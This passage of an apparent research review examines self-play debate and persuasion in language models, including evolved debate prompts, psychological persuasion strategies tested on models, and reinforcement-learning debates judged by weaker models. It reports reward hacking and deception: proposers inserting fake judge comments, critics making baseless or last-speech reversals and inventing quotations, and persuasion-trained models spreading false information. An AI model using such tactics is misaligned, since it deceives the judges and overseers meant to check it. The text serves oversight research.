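|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Persuasion had the lower gap in 10 of the 12 conditions, by as much as 13.9 points. Truth had the lower gap in the other two, with the 32-billion-parameter model on 100 questions and with the largest model on five questions. Reedi counts persuasion's advantage as statistically significant in eight conditions.

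The differences were largest in the tests with the fewest questions. With three training questions and three test questions, one unusually easy story can change the result substantially. The confidence intervals don't account for this because the researchers resampled the strategies, not the questions. On 100 questions, persuasion led by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 points for the largest, while truth led by 1.6 points for the middle-sized model.

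It is also odd to reward a negative gap. The largest model's gap of −7.1 on three questions means the persuasive prompts did better on new questions than on the ones they were evolved on, most likely because the new ones were easier. Reedi and colleagues count this as a 9.7-point advantage over truth, even though truth's gap of 2.6 was closer to zero.

It is also unclear what the persuasion figures measure. The thesis defines the gap by accuracy for both methods, but according to its description of the tests, they produced win rates for persuasion and accuracy scores for truth. If the persuasion gaps came from win rates, the comparison would be unfair. Every win for one strategy is a loss for another, so average win rates tend to stay near 50% on any set of questions, and the gap would be small whether or not the strategies were transferable.

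The two conditions differed in more than their objective, although Reedi and colleagues say that they changed only that. The truth condition also evolved pairs of prompts instead of single ones, and its mutator had instructions to make the prompts more truth-seeking. Either difference could affect how well the results transfer.

Even if the advantage is real, it need not come from better reasoning. A tactic that doesn't depend on the story, such as posing as an expert, will work about equally well on any story. Ying and colleagues saw something similar when they tested strategies evolved in one bidding scenario on nine others. Two of the models they had steered towards deception won every contract, but one of these won 67% when steered towards honesty. Unlike an honest bid, which has to fit the particular job, a false claim of experience can go into any bid.

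The best evidence that persuasion and accuracy went together is a correlation of 0.89 between a prompt's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions. It comes from the smallest model and ten questions, and it includes the inept family, whose prompts were selected for being incoherent. Those prompts would presumably do badly on both measures, which would produce much of the correlation but give little evidence about the highest-rated prompts. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception.

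### How good was the human baseline?

The seeds are very weak examples of human strategy. "You're god" contains no advice for a debater, and "There is a rise of feminism" isn't even an instruction. An evolved strategy could improve on these by adding concrete advice and still be no better than what a debate coach would write. People also chose the seven families, some of which come from the psychology of persuasion, and the mutator was instructed to stay within them. It is not obvious how a strategy outside all seven could have emerged.

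Better human-written instructions were readily available. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment had a short guide with advice to combine logic with rhetoric, point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning, and answer criticism of their own case. Though basic, the guide covers how to respond to an opponent, which none of the 35 seeds does in any detail.

The quality of the starting point may matter a great deal in this kind of search. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 models through evolutionary searches on eight tasks, including route planning and prompt writing. The successful models made frequent small improvements close to solutions that already worked. The novelty of a model's proposals did not predict its final performance. None of the tasks involved persuasion, but if debate is similar, a search that starts from the seed "You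 lie" is more likely to produce a polished way of lying than a new kind of argument.

In *DarwinTOD* (2026), which evolves strategies for dialogue systems that help users complete tasks, experts rated the results without knowing which model or generation had produced them. The ratings were meant partly to show whether the strategies matched human-written ones in quality, and they depended heavily on the underlying model. DebateQD has no expert ratings of this kind. It could also have made the comparison more directly, with little extra effort, by entering a guide written by an experienced debater in the same tournament as a 36th strategy.

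## Models given psychologists' strategies and models left to their own

DebateQD's seeds were such poor advice that beating them reveals little about how much good human guidance helps. Two other experiments measured this by having the same models argue with and without written strategies. Neither trained debaters by self-play, but the results indicate how much a self-play debater would have to discover to match a model given the advice.

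### Persuading models of false facts

In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models try to convince other models of false statements from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true fact with a false alternative. For example, the poet Eugen Roth worked in Munich, and the persuader had to convince the listener that he had worked in Paris. The persuader wrote one long paragraph, with no opponent arguing the other side, as in consultancy. It succeeded if the listener then gave the false answer.

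Three of the models were small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3), and the fourth was GPT-4o. In the first phase, each model tried to persuade all four, including a copy of itself, without advice. The best persuader succeeded only about half the time. Success fell when the researchers reworded the question, so the listeners had hardly formed stable new beliefs.

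Ju and colleagues blame the low success rates on "repetitive" tactics, meaning that the models kept using the same few approaches. When GPT-4o sorted the unguided messages by strategy, it classed 71% of Llama's as well-reasoned argument. The models seldom repeated their own points, and GPT-4o found that only 19 of the four models' 7,676 messages relied on repetition.

In the second phase, the prompt named one of eleven strategies from psychology and described it in a few sentences. Each model now had to persuade a copy of itself. The table shows the percentage of 1,919 attempts that succeeded for the three small models:

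| Strategy | Llama | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 44 | 68 |
| Fluency (clear, rhythmic, memorable wording) | 41 | 53 | 76 |
| Repetition (the same point in different words) | 26 | 55 | 73 |
| Scarcity (the information is rare or exclusive) | 42 | 46 | 69 |
| Framing (stress losses, emotions or morals) | 36 | 40 | 73 |
| Argument quality (sound, well-supported reasoning) | 32 | 41 | 65 |
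| Argument quantity (many shallow arguments) | 24 | 48 | 70 |
| Authority (pose as a respected expert) | 33 | 42 | 61 |
| Conformity (most people agree) | 21 | 43 | 71 |
| Affective forecasting (disagreeing will bring regret) | 26 | 43 | 69 |
| Information isolation (trust no other source) | 13 | 44 | 59 |
| Flattery | 21 | 34 | 66 |

GPT-4o's success rose from about 19% with no strategy to about 30% with fluency.

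Ju and colleagues conclude that no strategy works best for every model and topic. Information isolation, for instance, cut Llama's success by more than half but was Qwen's best strategy for statements about everyday life. Still, the fluency strategy beat the unguided prompt for every model in all four topic groups, and it ranked first or second in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and topic group.

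Asking for sound reasoning, by contrast, lowered success for three of the four models. That is to be expected when every claim is false, because the persuader has no sound case to make. The strategies could rank quite differently on the voting age, where both sides have good reasons.

Rhythm and repetition may also work because a model listener can respond to the words of a message without processing its argument. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced how a persuasive passage changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Some parts of the network detect keywords in the passage, such as the name of the wrong country. They change which option a few later parts attend to, and those later parts copy that option. The same mechanism appeared in four families of open models. Repeating the false answer would plausibly trigger this mechanism, but this is a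 guess, since Ju's listeners apparently answered without a list of options.

### Learning to choose a strategy

Because the best strategy varied, Ju and colleagues tried to train the three small models to choose a strategy themselves. They used 3,000 false claims and messages that the model had written with the various strategies or with none. They dropped claims on which all the messages succeeded or all failed. For each remaining claim, they paired messages that had persuaded the listener with messages that had not, then used the pairs for preference tuning.

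If a model has learned to choose well, it should do better when the prompt names no strategy. The table compares its success in that case with its success under the best of the eleven strategy prompts:

| Success rate (%) | Llama | Qwen | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy named, before training | 29.0 | 44.4 | 68.1 |
| No strategy named, after training | 30.2 | 40.8 | 69.6 |
| Best strategy prompt, before training | 41.6 | 55.3 | 76.1 |
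| Best strategy prompt, after training | 43.7 | 55.5 | 76.9 |

When the prompt named no strategy, Llama and Falcon improved by less than two points after training, which could be chance, and Qwen got worse. All three still did much worse than the untrained models did with the best single prompt. Ju and colleagues report that training significantly improved persuasion, but most of the evidence comes from prompts that named a strategy. With those prompts, success rose in 25 of 33 comparisons, although Qwen did worse with seven of the eleven strategies.

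After training, the models chose the strategies that worked only slightly more often. Scarcity was Llama's best strategy, yet Llama used it in only 22 of its 1,919 unguided messages after training, up from 8. The number of Falcon's messages that fitted none of the eleven strategies rose from 72 to 207. These could include new tactics or muddled messages, but Ju and colleagues do not describe their contents.

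In later work, Zeng et al. (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, train a model to pick one of 27 named strategies at each turn of a conversation about donating to charity. *DiPS* (2026) describes a similar system that switches between personas as the listener responds. Both systems could learn new sequences of known tactics but cannot select a tactic that is missing from their lists.

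Even a well-chosen strategy from a list may do little to persuade people. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) analyses 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate, and reports that the categories of strategy only weakly predicted donations and that attempts to induce guilt backfired.

A model trained without a list of strategies has more freedom, which it may use to deceive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for shifting a model listener's beliefs. The models came to rely much more on false information and misrepresentation, especially when the listener was hard to persuade.

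### Five labels for real arguments

The second experiment used contested questions and human raters. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SAD*, used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it, to build a dataset of 392,822 dialogues on 20,619 topics. One topic is whether only medical doctors should be called "doctor" in a clinic.

Liu and colleagues took five strategies from textbooks on argument: question, causality, example, analogy and statement. A statement presents a fact or opinion, so it hardly counts as a strategy. Workers with debating experience judged separately for each strategy whether the writer of an argument had used it, so an argument could receive several labels. Three examiners then checked a sample of 200 arguments, and all three agreed with 86.5% of the labels. Agreement was lowest for analogy, at 78.4%.

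Liu and colleagues tested whether the labels help by giving models a topic and the discussion so far and asking for the next reply. One version of the prompt also named and explained a strategy, apparently taken from the label on the real reply at that point. If so, the models were also given a person's judgment about what kind of reply suited the discussion.

Five graduate students with debating experience rated replies to 100 examples. They scored persuasiveness from 1 to 3, where 3 was best:

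| Model | No strategy | With strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.46 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 1.83 | 2.24 |

The models were preference-tuned on pairs of forum replies to the same comment, where human readers had given one reply many more votes than the other. Llama gained more from fine-tuning, which added 0.44 points without a strategy and 0.48 with one, than from being given a named strategy, which added 0.13 before fine-tuning and 0.17 after. The difference is less clear for Qwen, which gained 0.37 from fine-tuning alone and another 0.41 when a strategy was then named.

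Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for these ratings. If scores typically varied by half a point from one reply to the next, a difference of 0.13 would be just under two standard errors. The evidence that the label helps the untrained models is therefore only suggestive, while the evidence that fine-tuning helps looks solid. The students rated how persuasive a reply seemed, and nobody measured whether it changed their minds.

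GPT-4.1 rated the persuasiveness of replies from 30 models on a five-point scale. Naming a strategy raised the score for 15 models and lowered it for the other 15, so it had no general benefit. Eight of the nine weakest models, which scored below 3 without a strategy, improved, compared with seven of the other 21. Random variation would produce some of this pattern, because models with unluckily low first scores tend to do better the second time. The two largest gains came from 4-billion-parameter models whose replies were also much less coherent without a strategy, so the longer prompt may just have helped them understand the task.

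GPT-4.1 also missed the largest effect that the students saw. It scored Llama's replies without a strategy at 2.79 before fine-tuning and 2.77 afterwards.

### New knowledge or a reminder

Written guidance could help a model by giving it knowledge it lacks or by prompting it to use knowledge it already has. If guidance is mainly a reminder, rewarding wins in self-play might bring out the same tactics without any human list, but if it supplies missing knowledge, self-play would have to rediscover that knowledge.

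The instructions were short, which favours the reminder explanation. Qwen could already make a point several times in different words, but it rarely did so until the prompt asked for it, and then its success rose by 11 points. Larger models can also use many techniques but use them unevenly. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined five models in simulated everyday conversations and found 35 of 40 known persuasion techniques without asking for any of them. Logical appeals appeared in 69% of replies. When the prompt asked the models to be as persuasive as possible, they relied on logic and framing even more. A general request to persuade evidently makes a model do more of what it already does, whereas naming a strategy can lead it to do something else.

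An example from Liu and colleagues also supports this. They asked a small version of GPT-4.1 whether Congress should standardise federal elections. Its answers cited the Constitution and the Voting Rights Act with or without a strategy. When the prompt told it to use examples and questions, its answer also included a Supreme Court case and a question about how national standards could respect the states' autonomy. The prompt's description of the strategy did not mention election law, so the case must have come from the model's training.

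Other results suggest that the models did lack some information, though not about the tactics themselves. Left to itself, Qwen used flattery more than any other strategy, but flattery was its least successful. Qwen could flatter but lacked the information that flattery would fail with this listener. The psychologists' list didn't contain that information either, and Ju and colleagues found it only by trying all eleven strategies. Forum votes likewise gave Liu's models information about readers' preferences that the five labels could not provide. Naming a strategy also helped Qwen about three times as much after fine-tuning as before, perhaps because it had learned to carry out the strategies better.

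These models therefore seem to have been able to use most of the tactics, but not to choose the ones that would work on a particular audience. A model could in principle learn this from wins and losses in self-play, although it barely did in Ju's training. A cleaner test would compare giving a model a strategy's name alone, the name with an explanation, and an irrelevant instruction of the same length. If the name alone worked as well as the name with an explanation, the model would hardly need to be taught the strategy.

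### Small models and model listeners

Most of this evidence comes from small models, and stronger ones may need guidance less or follow it better. GPT-4o gained 11 points from the fluency prompt, so the benefit isn't limited to weak models. But persuasive ability varies greatly between models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 shifted a small Llama listener's beliefs significantly more than other models.

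Another problem is that Ju uses copies as listeners, so a high success rate may reflect a gullible listener as much as a skilled persuader. Tests on people avoid this problem. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of prompting and further training with 76,977 participants.

Model listeners are also poor substitutes for human ones. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) gave eight models 3,016 pairs of ChangeMyView replies. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. The models played the poster and judged each reply separately. Their agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and GPT-5.5 scored highest. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so an argument that persuades another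 model may still fail to persuade a human audience.

Chen and colleagues also found that appeals to credibility worked better on models than on people and that purely emotional appeals worked worse, though only about 60 replies were purely emotional. The most important difference for self-play is that replies sharing fewer words with the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Few shared words are only a rough sign of a new argument, but if the judges in self-play have the same preference as these models, training will steer debaters away from the new arguments it is supposed to find.

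## Reinforcement learning and search in mathematics and coding debates

Mathematics and programming problems can reveal whether a debater is only learning its judge's quirks, because a computer can check whether the winning side was right. In 2026, three groups of researchers used such problems to study how competing before an AI judge affects a model's arguments.

All three used the same basic debate. A proposer writes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and a weaker model judges whether to accept it. The proposer chooses its own answer, whereas in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* one side always had to defend a wrong one. None of the experiments had a human audience. But two used reinforcement learning, which updates the model after every batch of debates instead of only twice, and both describe the tactics the debaters learned.

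### What an answer key shows

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the correct answers out of debate training and used them only to measure the results. They ultimately want to use debate for tasks that have no answer key to train on, such as open-ended research and trade-offs between values. Withholding the answers imitates that situation while still letting the researchers see when something goes wrong.

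They tracked the proposer's reward, the accuracy of its answers, and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. For the judge they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects.

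Suppose a proposer solves 70 problems out of 100 both before and after training, and learns only to sound more convincing:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions accepted | 70% | 97% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 60 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 10 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Judge's MCC | 0.52 | 0.14 |

On a contested question, only the first row would be available.

An answer key shows whether a solution's final answer is correct, but not whether its reasoning is sound or whether a critic who rightly rejects the solution has given a valid reason.

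### A critic that attacked everything

Alongside their own experiment, Kenton and colleagues discuss one by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the short version of the debate, the judge ruled straight after the critique. In the long version, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic responded before the judge ruled. For comparison, they trained one proposer with no critic and another whose reward came directly from the answer key.

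The proposals became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the true answers, as Wells and colleagues had expected. That ranking comes from a single random seed, so it could change in a repeat. The ranking disappeared when Qwen was the judge, probably because Qwen could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model had nearly mastered these problems, and that Wells and colleagues apparently limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to make room for improvement. Some of the gain may therefore have come from learning to apply existing skills within that limit.

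The critic learned to condemn every proposal, whether right or wrong. It repeatedly called solutions incomplete and inadequate in strong, emotive language, without identifying a real error. Wells and colleagues call these spurious critiques. In the long debates, the critic agreed in its first speech that the proposal appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in its last. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and so did the stronger judge, though the increase was slower.

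The proposals kept improving while the judge became less reliable, probably because the training compares several attempts at the same problem and rewards each one relative to their average. For example, if correct proposals still get 20% of the judge's support after the critic's attacks, incorrect ones get 5%, and half the attempts are correct, the average is 12.5%. Correct attempts then score 7.5 points above the average and incorrect ones 7.5 points below. Weaker attacks might have left them at 90% and 75%, with the same difference between them. Attacks that lower every proposal's score equally don't change the rewards, and the proposer can learn from whatever difference remains.

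Self-play clearly produced these tactics, since nobody had told the critic to use them and the prompts even encouraged debaters to seek the truth. But confident, unfounded criticism is hardly a discovery. The reversal is more interesting because it exploits the order of speeches, with the critic making its real attack only when the proposer can no longer reply. Human debaters know this trick well, and many debating formats forbid new arguments in the closing speeches to prevent it. The closest parallel in Go is AlphaGo Zero's rediscovery of corner sequences that professionals already played.

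The reversal may also be less strategic than it looks. Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded early in training, before it had learned to attack. If Wells's critic did the same, training may have changed its final speech and left its polite opening mostly unchanged.

Neither tactic depends on the mathematics. The critic could make the same complaint about any solution, so it learned a way of conducting a debate, not a new argument about a problem. The rules encouraged this, since the critic earned its reward only when the judge rejected a proposal, and it always spoke last. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critics when the proposer exposes a baseless attack, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. They don't know whether these changes would be enough or whether critics would learn subtler tricks.

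### Slowing judge exploitation

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both roles. The judge was a frozen copy of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Both debaters could reason privately at any length, but the judge saw only the finished solution and critique.

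Without a critic, the proposer blatantly exploited the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if they came from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly just repeated the proposer's steps.

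With a critic in the debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the impersonation did not take hold. The proposer's accuracy rose and then levelled off. Its peak accuracy on problems outside the training set was 74.74%, compared with 72.63% without a critic and 77.30% with the true answers as the reward. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

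The 45% figure makes a gain of two percentage points sound rather large, and it depends on a single training run with the true answers. The share would have been 37% if that run had peaked one point higher and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

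The results after the peak are more impressive. A developer with an answer key could stop training the model without a critic when it performed best and lose only two points. But nobody would know when to stop without an answer key, and the model would keep getting worse while its scores improved.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the opponent. To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only half of each batch went towards improving solutions. This slowed learning overall and presumably slowed the exploitation too. A run without a critic at the same slow rate would have helped to separate these effects. But slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because preliminary debates with a critic that did not learn did no better than training without a critic.

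Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and rewarding whichever it preferred, but the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster. In the reading-comprehension debates, by contrast, most of the benefit came from hearing both sides. One likely reason for the difference is that those debates always had a speaker for the correct answer. When the same proposer writes both solutions, both can be wrong, and the judge will then reward the more polished one.

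A smaller experiment had a worse outcome. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on reading comprehension. One copy broke claims into smaller claims, and the other estimated how likely each was to be true. The first was rewarded partly for finding claims that the second had misjudged. In theory, honest play should win this game, but the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a basic mismatch between the theory and the way models learn. They may be right, but their evidence is weak because the model was very small and the copy that made claims received at most 20 updates.

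### How the critic won by length

Debate made the proposer slower to exploit the judge, but it let the critic exploit the judge instead. In early experiments with no word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues add on their team's blog that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

The judge tended to favour longer text, and the critic could exploit this bias more easily because it spoke second and could tailor its attack to the solution. Once the critic wins nearly every time, the proposer has little left to learn from, because correct and incorrect solutions both earn 0 if all eight of the judge's votes go against every attempt. Wells's critic left enough difference between their rewards for the proposer to keep improving, but unlimited length apparently did not.

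Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with each extra word. All three limits kept training stable and led to similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic argued more aggressively, using bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer stayed about as accurate.

The 150-word limit keeps a critic from properly explaining a subtle error. Nobody has measured how much this weakened the critiques, since that would take a judge who reads long critiques without being swayed by their length. The limit would probably do more harm on a contested question. Pointing out a wrong step in a calculation takes a sentence, but an argument about the voting age may have to establish what 16-year-olds know about politics, whether that knowledge matters, and how the same standard would apply to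 adults. A strict limit favours arguments that sound convincing when stated briefly, and these need not be the strongest.

Even within the limit, only some of the critic's attacks were worth making. It learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified, which the judge found convincing and which may well be useful. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles occasionally won a vote or two but rarely a majority. The critic often used capital letters and claimed to have found a "catastrophic" flaw.

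The developers do not regard every dishonest critique as a failure. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, which makes sense if the aim is a model that solves problems correctly. The discarded critiques are more relevant to the search for new persuasive arguments, but they were mostly crude.

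### When the reward overrode the instructions

In this experiment, Kenton and colleagues wrote two prompts for the critic, each setting out a strategy. One told it to act as an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions and mentioned only errors that changed the answer. The other asked for the strongest possible evidence against the solution. After training, critics with either prompt behaved in the same adversarial, nitpicking way.

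The same thing happened when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. Early in training it followed the instruction, though its output sometimes revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, because correct solutions were easier to defend. It reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions.

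Training of this kind can therefore make a model stop following the human-written strategy it starts with. When comparing self-play with human-written strategies, one can't assume that a debater trained by self-play still follows an expert's advice just because the advice is in its prompt. But the experiment doesn't show that self-play found something better than good advice. The honest prompt asked the critic to do something that lowered its reward, so training was bound to weaken the prompt's influence. A debater might keep following advice on how to win for much longer.

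The tactics that replace the instructions depend on the judge. Kenton and colleagues also ran debates with a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic began to bluff by inventing quotations, falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the question, and putting its claims in capitals. When the proposer could reply, it adopted the same style, yet the judge began to take the mathematics into account again. With that reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no reply. The extra speech did not help the normal judge.

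Kenton and colleagues suggest that training finds tricks so readily because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific. They repeated the experiment with a fifth of the training problems, and the gap between rewards on those problems and rewards on new ones grew far more with rewards from the answer key than with rewards from the judge. Learning to convince the judge thus carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did. If their explanation is right, self-play will tend to find general tactics before arguments about a particular topic, because a general tactic helps in every debate and a particular argument in only a few. DebateQD's evolved prompts, which had debaters pose as experts on any subject, fit this pattern.

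Another test suggests that knowing the truth and persuading the judge of it are different skills. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned reasonably well when trained only to say whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from.

The critic also stopped improving early. The researchers matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. Later critics outperformed earlier ones until about a quarter of the way through training, and later proposers did so until about 40%. After that, neither improved consistently. There was no sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared, but the steadily rising challenge that makes self-play so productive in Go seems to have ended fairly soon.

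### Searching a tree of arguments

Because reinforcement learning is expensive and sensitive to its settings, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, imitated self-play by sampling. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. That comes to about 52,500 speeches and $500 per question. The main debater was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge, an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, scored every branch of the resulting tree of speeches.

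The researchers could then simulate a stronger or weaker player by changing how often it chose its best options. Suppose a player draws *n* speeches at random from a pool of *N*, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that it keeps the speech that ranks *r*-th from the bottom is

P = (*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

With 50 speeches, the top speech has a 2% chance of being chosen at *n* = 1, 18% at *n* = 10 and 33% at *n* = 20. The critic chooses first in the calculation, using a reversed ranking that favours the critiques that most damage the proposer. Each solution then gets a new score based on how well it survives those critiques, and the proposer chooses by that score. This is a softened version of the game in which each argument is judged by its worst case. The method also lets the researchers strengthen one player without changing the other,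 which is difficult in real training.

The main tests covered 28 questions. Ten were programming problems, and the rest were visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark or proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in some attempts, but no more than 60%.

Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming problems, even as the judge's approval rose. On the visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on the programming problems and the proofs. A rebuttal reduced accuracy on the proofs but improved it further on the programming problems and puzzles, where debate also did better than letting the proposer reason for longer.

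Making the critic stronger, however, had no measurable effect on accuracy. Selecting the best of ten critiques worked about as well as using an ordinary one, and the same was true of rebuttals. The pattern held for other debaters and judges and for another 30 randomly chosen questions. An ordinary critic with a human-written prompt provided nearly all the benefit, which is discouraging for the idea that competition gradually draws out better arguments.

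Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that training a critic is useless. Stronger selection makes the estimates noisier because they depend on only a few speeches, so the method could easily miss a small improvement. The proposer may not have been under enough pressure to find weaknesses in the ordinary critic. The researchers tried few questions and did not test how much the results depended on the prompts. They also turned off Sonnet's private reasoning to save money, which especially hurt the critic. The critic often listed several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to doubt it.

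This might explain why Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about critics that don't learn. Their proposer trained for long enough to discover what a fixed critic would miss, whereas Arcadia Alignment's proposer only chose among 50 solutions written in advance. But Kenton and colleagues' comparison was preliminary, so the two results may disagree less than they seem to.

A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post separates the effect of averaging the judge's scores over all the extra critiques from the effect of selecting the most damaging one. Averaging helped a great deal, while selection added little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit of extra critiques may therefore come from making an erratic judge more consistent.

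### A winning counterexample with the wrong number

Results for individual problems differed from the average. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems. The most effective way to defeat a faulty program was to find an input on which it gave the wrong result. The transcripts suggest that selecting among many critiques helped because the critic could find such an input only some of the time. On another problem, even the best critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting among them made the results worse.

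In one published example, the task is to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a tree with several arms. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one sample answer provided. An ordinary critique tried several small cases, dismissed the formula's repeated matches as accidental, and called it wrong anyway. The judge still gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique considered a tree with two arms of length one, gave the correct answer as 4, and pointed out that the formula gives 6. The proposer's score fell to zero.

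The formula is indeed wrong for this tree, but the correct answer is 5. The walker takes one step to reach the first endpoint and one step back to the centre. From there it has an even chance of reaching the other endpoint on each try, and each failed try costs two steps. If *h* is the expected number of steps still needed from the centre, then

*h* = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + *h*), so *h* = 3

and the total is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Arcadia Alignment describes the critique as successfully computing a counterexample. The critic did find an input that defeats the formula, but it got the crucial number wrong and still persuaded the judge completely.

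Scored against the answer key, this debate would count as a success, because the judge rightly rejected the solution. But even a simple numerical argument can win with a mistake at its centre, so showing that self-play had found a better argument would require checking the argument itself as well as the verdict.

The counterexample is still the closest thing to a new argument in these experiments. Unlike a capitalised warning about a catastrophic flaw, it concerns a particular problem and would be useless against most others. Selection favoured it because the judge could respond to a specific number, even though the judge evidently did not check that number carefully enough.

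### Arguments that sampling cannot reach

Best-of-N can only select from outputs the model already generates. A critique that appears once in 10,000 attempts has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in a pool of 50, so Arcadia Alignment's experiment, in which a stronger critic did not help, provides little evidence about critiques this rare.

Reinforcement learning can go further because each success changes what the model says next. If every round of training doubled the odds of a behaviour, one that started at odds of one in a million would reach a probability of about 50% after 20 rounds, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Real training is much less regular, but the example shows how quickly a rare tactic can become common. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, the fake comments from the judge came to appear in almost every solution.

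However, training can only reinforce what the model has tried. To reach a very rare behaviour, it usually needs a series of intermediate versions that each win slightly more often than the last. Many rhetorical tactics come in degrees, so if the judge responds to a slightly harsher or longer critique, the next one can go further. But a critic gets no credit from an attentive judge for an input that only nearly breaks a program. Reinforcement learning therefore has no such gradual path to any particular counterexample, though it could still improve the skill of looking for them.

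This may partly explain why the trained critics became harsh and wordy instead of insightful. A new argument on a contested question could have the same problem. If an argument for lowering the voting age depends on three facts that nobody has combined before, a speech with only two of them may be no more persuasive than a speech with none. Self-play would then have to produce the whole combination by chance before it could reward the argument. If each fact helps a little on its own, the search is far easier.

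Arcadia Alignment also notes that its method, unlike reinforcement learning, chooses separately for each question, so it can't develop a habit that works across all of them. The method may therefore underestimate both the useful skills and the tricks that reinforcement learning would find.

### When a critic is worth listening to

Critics have helped in some experiments and hurt in others. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) identify a condition that may explain part of this variation. A critic helps if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone, and if the judge then checks what the critic says.

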